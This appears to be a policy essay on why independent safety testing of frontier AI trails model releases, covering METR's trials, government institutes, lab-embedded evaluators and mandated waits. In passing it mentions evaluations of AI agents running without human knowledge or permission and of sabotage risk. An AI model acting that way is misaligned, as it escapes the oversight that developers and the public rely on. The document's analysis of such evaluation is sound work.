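In its post on the Active Site trial, METR proposed a series of in-depth randomised trials, perhaps two a year at first. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The 2025 trial was one such check, and it found that novices achieved far less in a laboratory than experts had expected from the scores. Another trial six months later could have shown whether that gap was closing.

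One trial can cover several models, so not every release would need its own, but the results would still lag. Active Site published its results 180 days after its last session. If trials ended six months apart and each took that long to publish, the newest result would be six months old when it appeared and a year old when the next one replaced it. With a new model every 56 days, that is three to six releases behind. If the organisers published a short note on the main result 40 days after the last session, the newest evidence would be between 40 and about 220 days old, or at most four releases behind.

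METR also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Organisers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they did as new models came out. This would remove the six-month gap, but very few people would test each model. Active Site's 153 participants, spread evenly over a year, would be about 13 a month, half of them without AI. That is far too few to draw conclusions about a single model, so the trial could only show a trend over a year or more. Anthropic's average gap between releases is also eight weeks, so many participants would finish an eight-week task with a model that had just been superseded.

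Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at Active Site's $1.9 million per trial, but money isn't the main obstacle. METR thinks the scarce resource is people, especially those who can run a large operation well. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, so two trials a year would need at least two teams at that pace. One trial would also fall during the academic year, when few undergraduates are free, so the organisers would probably have to recruit different people or pay them more.

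Trials with expert teams would be harder still. Success is easy to define when a participant follows an established protocol, but much harder when a team is trying to design something new. The research also needs closer oversight because its results could be misused. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

METR's proposal requires the developer to be able to reverse a release to a meaningful degree. According to the proposal, a twice-yearly trial wouldn't be enough if the release can't be undone, the stakes between trials are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

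A closed model normally meets the condition. If a developer releases one just too late for a trial, the next trial covers it, and a result comes out seven months to a year after the release. The developer can then tighten the safeguards for every customer at once, though it can't take back answers that people already have.

The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it doesn't control the copies people have made. The higher risk continues after the trial's results come out, and it may grow as people build better tools around the model. To prevent the harm, the trial would have to finish before the release.

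Trials of closed models could partly solve this problem. The strongest models are usually closed, and open-weight models tend to reach a similar level some months later, so the results could warn open-weight developers before they release anything comparable. But this works only if those developers wait for the results and the models are similar in the ways that matter.

### Government testing institutes

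Neither the British nor the American institute can force a company to hand over a model.

The UK AI Security Institute has the better record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with building evaluation tools that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted. But they point out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and that its early access to models has been under threat. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

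British politicians disagree about whether to change this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's oversight of AI, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and weak safeguards for releases that can't be undone. METR's condition is meant to deal with the last of these problems.

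The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing less than three weeks later. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds warned that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. This is a reasonable worry for a country whose institute tests mostly foreign models. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers but is "treading a delicate path". A voluntary system avoids provoking developers, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep cooperating, so access is insecure even without a law.

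The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is in worse shape. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press investigated it in a story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It lost one director within days of hiring them in April and the next after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

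Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both may be right, but if the center doesn't publish its findings, outsiders can't tell whether politics has affected them.

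The American center's budget also limits what it could do. Two trials a year on the scale of Active Site's would take 38% of its money, but only about 5% of the British institute's. METR suggests that government institutes could run such trials, but at present only Britain's could easily afford them.

A separate American scheme comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which developers can give the government early access to some models. The White House finalised the scheme's testing framework in August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework is voluntary and covers hacking, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), so it wouldn't replace a study of biological attack planning. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing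 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Think tanks have no formal place in this scheme. The "trusted partners" that get early access are mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, and the government hasn't published criteria for choosing them. The director of the National Security Agency currently sets the standard for which models need review and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Department of Defense name suitable FFRDCs as outside assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

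The argument for FFRDCs is that their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be a standing arrangement, since an FFRDC contract can run for five years at a time. But Liu's examples are centers with experience in AI and cybersecurity, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and Liu doesn't mention RAND's centers. The tests would also be classified, so a think tank that joined would probably give up publication, the most useful thing it offers. An FFRDC is independent of the developers but not of the agencies that sponsor it, and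 those agencies would decide what the public learned.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

METR now does much of its work inside the companies that build frontier models. The dates on its publications list show that it can finish some jobs very quickly.

| METR's work | Published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | None, since OpenAI announced the model that day |
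| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 | March 12, 2026 | 35 days after the model's release |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | August 26, 2026 | About 28 days after work began |
| Assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | November 5, 2026 | 85 days after work began |
| Review of the research section of Anthropic's August risk report | November 5, 2026 | 113 days after the date of the models it covers |

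METR's study of Anthropic's research is the best example of what inside access adds. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR published a week after the work ended, compared with about four months for RAND's exercise and six for Active Site's trial.

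METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times quite possible. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table describing the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

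That table makes the redactions much less harmful, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it was. But they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different conclusion.

Findings based on inside access can also go out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by the time the review came out, so the warning was about a superseded generation.

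The Hugging Face investigation was faster but had a narrower scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had started a week before OpenAI discussed the incident at a security conference on August 5, so the investigation took about four weeks. They produced a 91-page report and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

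OpenAI requested the investigation and, according to Fortune (2026), limited it to the events of July 7 to 13. Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) gives a longer period, June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes OpenAI's response after July 13. Who sets the scope matters because an accurate investigation can still miss the decisions most important to the public.

Anthropic has since made its arrangement more permanent. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to get access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides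 whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but the comparison is only partly right because bank examiners have a legal right to be there.

Anthropic also works with a much bigger evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, which is 20 times the American center's budget. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations. It concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information evaluators should see. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support the work.

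METR's work inside companies mostly concerns AI systems acting on their own. A think tank studying human attackers would gain less from working inside a company, because its exercises would still take weeks of participants' time. It could still get a model earlier, with the filters off, and finish the exercise nearer to release.

### What testers lose when they depend on goodwill

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026, to learn whether AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to be repeated regularly rather than tied to releases. METR has also listed the compromises it made, while most evaluators describe their independence in general terms.

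The agreements improved on METR's earlier ones in one important way, since the companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. However, each company could withdraw at any point before it had approved the release of its private information, and METR wouldn't have told the public. Companies could also remove details without METR disclosing the removal, unless METR judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

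METR says it offered these terms partly to keep good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that these choices changed them.

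The silent exit is probably the most harmful of these terms. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth left after seeing its results. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published picture will be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true. A think tank could mostly solve this problem by announcing at the start every company that has agreed to take part.

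METR can still criticise the companies it works with. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it criticised the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey Anthropic relied on. Anthropic continued to work with METR and gave it more access. This is encouraging, but it doesn't protect testers who criticise other companies.

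Some of the evidence also has to be public for anyone to agree on what counts as safe. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditors verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because those claims aren't yet precise enough to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. If the evidence stays private, outsiders have to rely on the evaluators' judgment and can't help improve the methods. This also applies to biology, although researchers there have some agreed methods, such as randomised trials with an internet-only group.

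### Making developers wait

Some proposals would slow developers instead of speeding up testers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

A wait of that length would be just long enough for a study with human participants, if the team had prepared everything in advance. RAND's exercise took seven weeks, which would leave 11 days of a 60-day wait for scoring and writing, or 41 days of a 90-day wait. Active Site's sessions took 57 days, which would leave three days of a 60-day wait. Either team could probably publish its main result within 90 days, but not a full report.

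But Amodei's wait applies to building the next model, not to releasing the current one. It is meant to address the risk that AI speeds up its own development faster than people can check it. A developer might be able to sell a model during the wait, in which case a study of human misuse would start no earlier than it does now. The study could still influence the safeguards on the next model, which most think-tank studies don't do.

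David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules for their own benefit, usually in ways that smaller rivals can't afford, Axios reported in December 2026. The objection is weakest against the wait, because whichever company had a much stronger model would have to wait and would lose the most time. It is stronger against compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Large companies can bear those costs more easily, and Anthropic is helping to pay for and design the evaluation system that the law might then require. Governments could answer part of the objection by choosing the evaluators themselves and exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

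Existing rules don't require much waiting before a model's release. The EU's code of practice only suggests 20 business days of testing to companies that sign it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are reporting laws, and neither requires a fixed testing period. The American executive order allows the government at most 30 days with a model.

A country acting alone also faces the problem Reynolds raised. If a small market imposes a wait, developers can launch there last or not at all. The United States could more easily impose a wait because many of the leading developers are American, but companies elsewhere wouldn't have to follow it.

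### Building safeguards before the result

A late study does less damage if the developer already has safeguards ready. METR separates when to start building a safeguard from when to switch it on. A developer can use benchmarks and forecasts to decide when to start building, long before trial results are available, and then use the trial to decide when to switch the safeguard on.

For example, suppose a safeguard takes four months to build and a trial takes about eight months from first session to publication, as Active Site's did. A developer that waits for the result before starting work would leave its model unprotected for a year. If it starts building when the trial starts, it can turn on the safeguard the day the result comes out. If it turns on the safeguard at launch, it would mostly learn from the trial whether the safeguard could be looser.

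Early deployment also lets attackers and customers find a safeguard's weak points, so the developer can fix them before the safeguard really matters. METR also thinks practice can reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that filters block. The launch of Claude Fable 5 showed that this is a real problem, and it affects biologists and doctors as well as the company. So it is often better to build and test a safeguard but switch it on only partly than to start with a strict one.

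Developers also need to decide in advance which result would make them act. METR gives a gap of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. In 2025, 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, so a gap that large would mean about 22% succeeding with it. A trial of Active Site's size would detect such a gap roughly four times in five, so a developer could reasonably commit to it as a trigger. A five-point trigger would be useless because a trial that small would usually miss the gap.

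Safeguards outside the model are even less affected by new releases. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report that proposes nine measures, including limiting access to the most dangerous biological data and tools, making materials harder to get, and looking for early signs of misuse. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", so there may still be time to put the measures in place.

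Restrictions on access to sensitive biological data work against attackers using any model, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. The danger of a dataset doesn't depend on which chatbot is newest, though stronger models may make the data easier to use. The main drawback is that restrictions can slow legitimate research, so Guerra suggests tiers of access that would still let legitimate scientists get the most sensitive data. RAND's 2024 study needed new results for every generation of chatbots, while its 2026 recommendations should remain useful through several.

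### What a think tank's own team would need

A think tank running studies like RAND's on a schedule would need a permanent staff. At Active Site's pace, two trials a year would take at least eight people, mostly in operations. A planning exercise without a laboratory should need fewer. The think tank would also need experts on retainer with dates booked in advance, since RAND had to get eight of them together for the same two days.

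Other preparation could carry over from one study to the next. An ethics board that has already approved a protocol can consider a new model as an amendment, as Active Site's board did with its amendments, though it would still have to review any big change. The team could draw on a shared task library, and it should keep a list of willing participants, with enough newcomers in each round that the results don't just measure practice.

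Tests also become less useful over time, and replacing them can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Biology tests don't have that cost, but they need specialists to write new questions and keep them secret.

A standing red team would also need ongoing security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. A team that keeps years of attack plans and sometimes has access to unfiltered models would be a more attractive target.

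The access contracts should be ready before any model is. They could copy the best terms METR has obtained: the company can't veto the conclusions, it sees the text a week in advance, and the report includes a statement of whether anything important is missing. The think tank should go further by announcing the participating companies at the start and having someone other than the company settle disputes about what is confidential. A government institute with suitable staff could settle those disputes. Companies may well refuse these terms at first, especially from a think tank with no record of protecting their secrets.

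METR suggests that AI companies pay into a common pool to fund the work. A pool would be more independent than a contract with one company, provided the companies commit for several years and can't withdraw after a bad result. Donors are the other obvious source. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, nearly 19 times the yearly cost of two trials on Active Site's scale. Funding from both would be safest, since a donor can lose interest and a company can object to a finding.

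The team should also plan for a developer that refuses to cooperate. In that case, the team can buy access to the public model on launch day, run the same exercise with the same scenarios and experts, and say in the report that the safeguards were on. The results would come a few weeks later than with early access. But a developer that knows the study will happen anyway has less to gain by refusing, and the think tank has less reason to soften what it writes.
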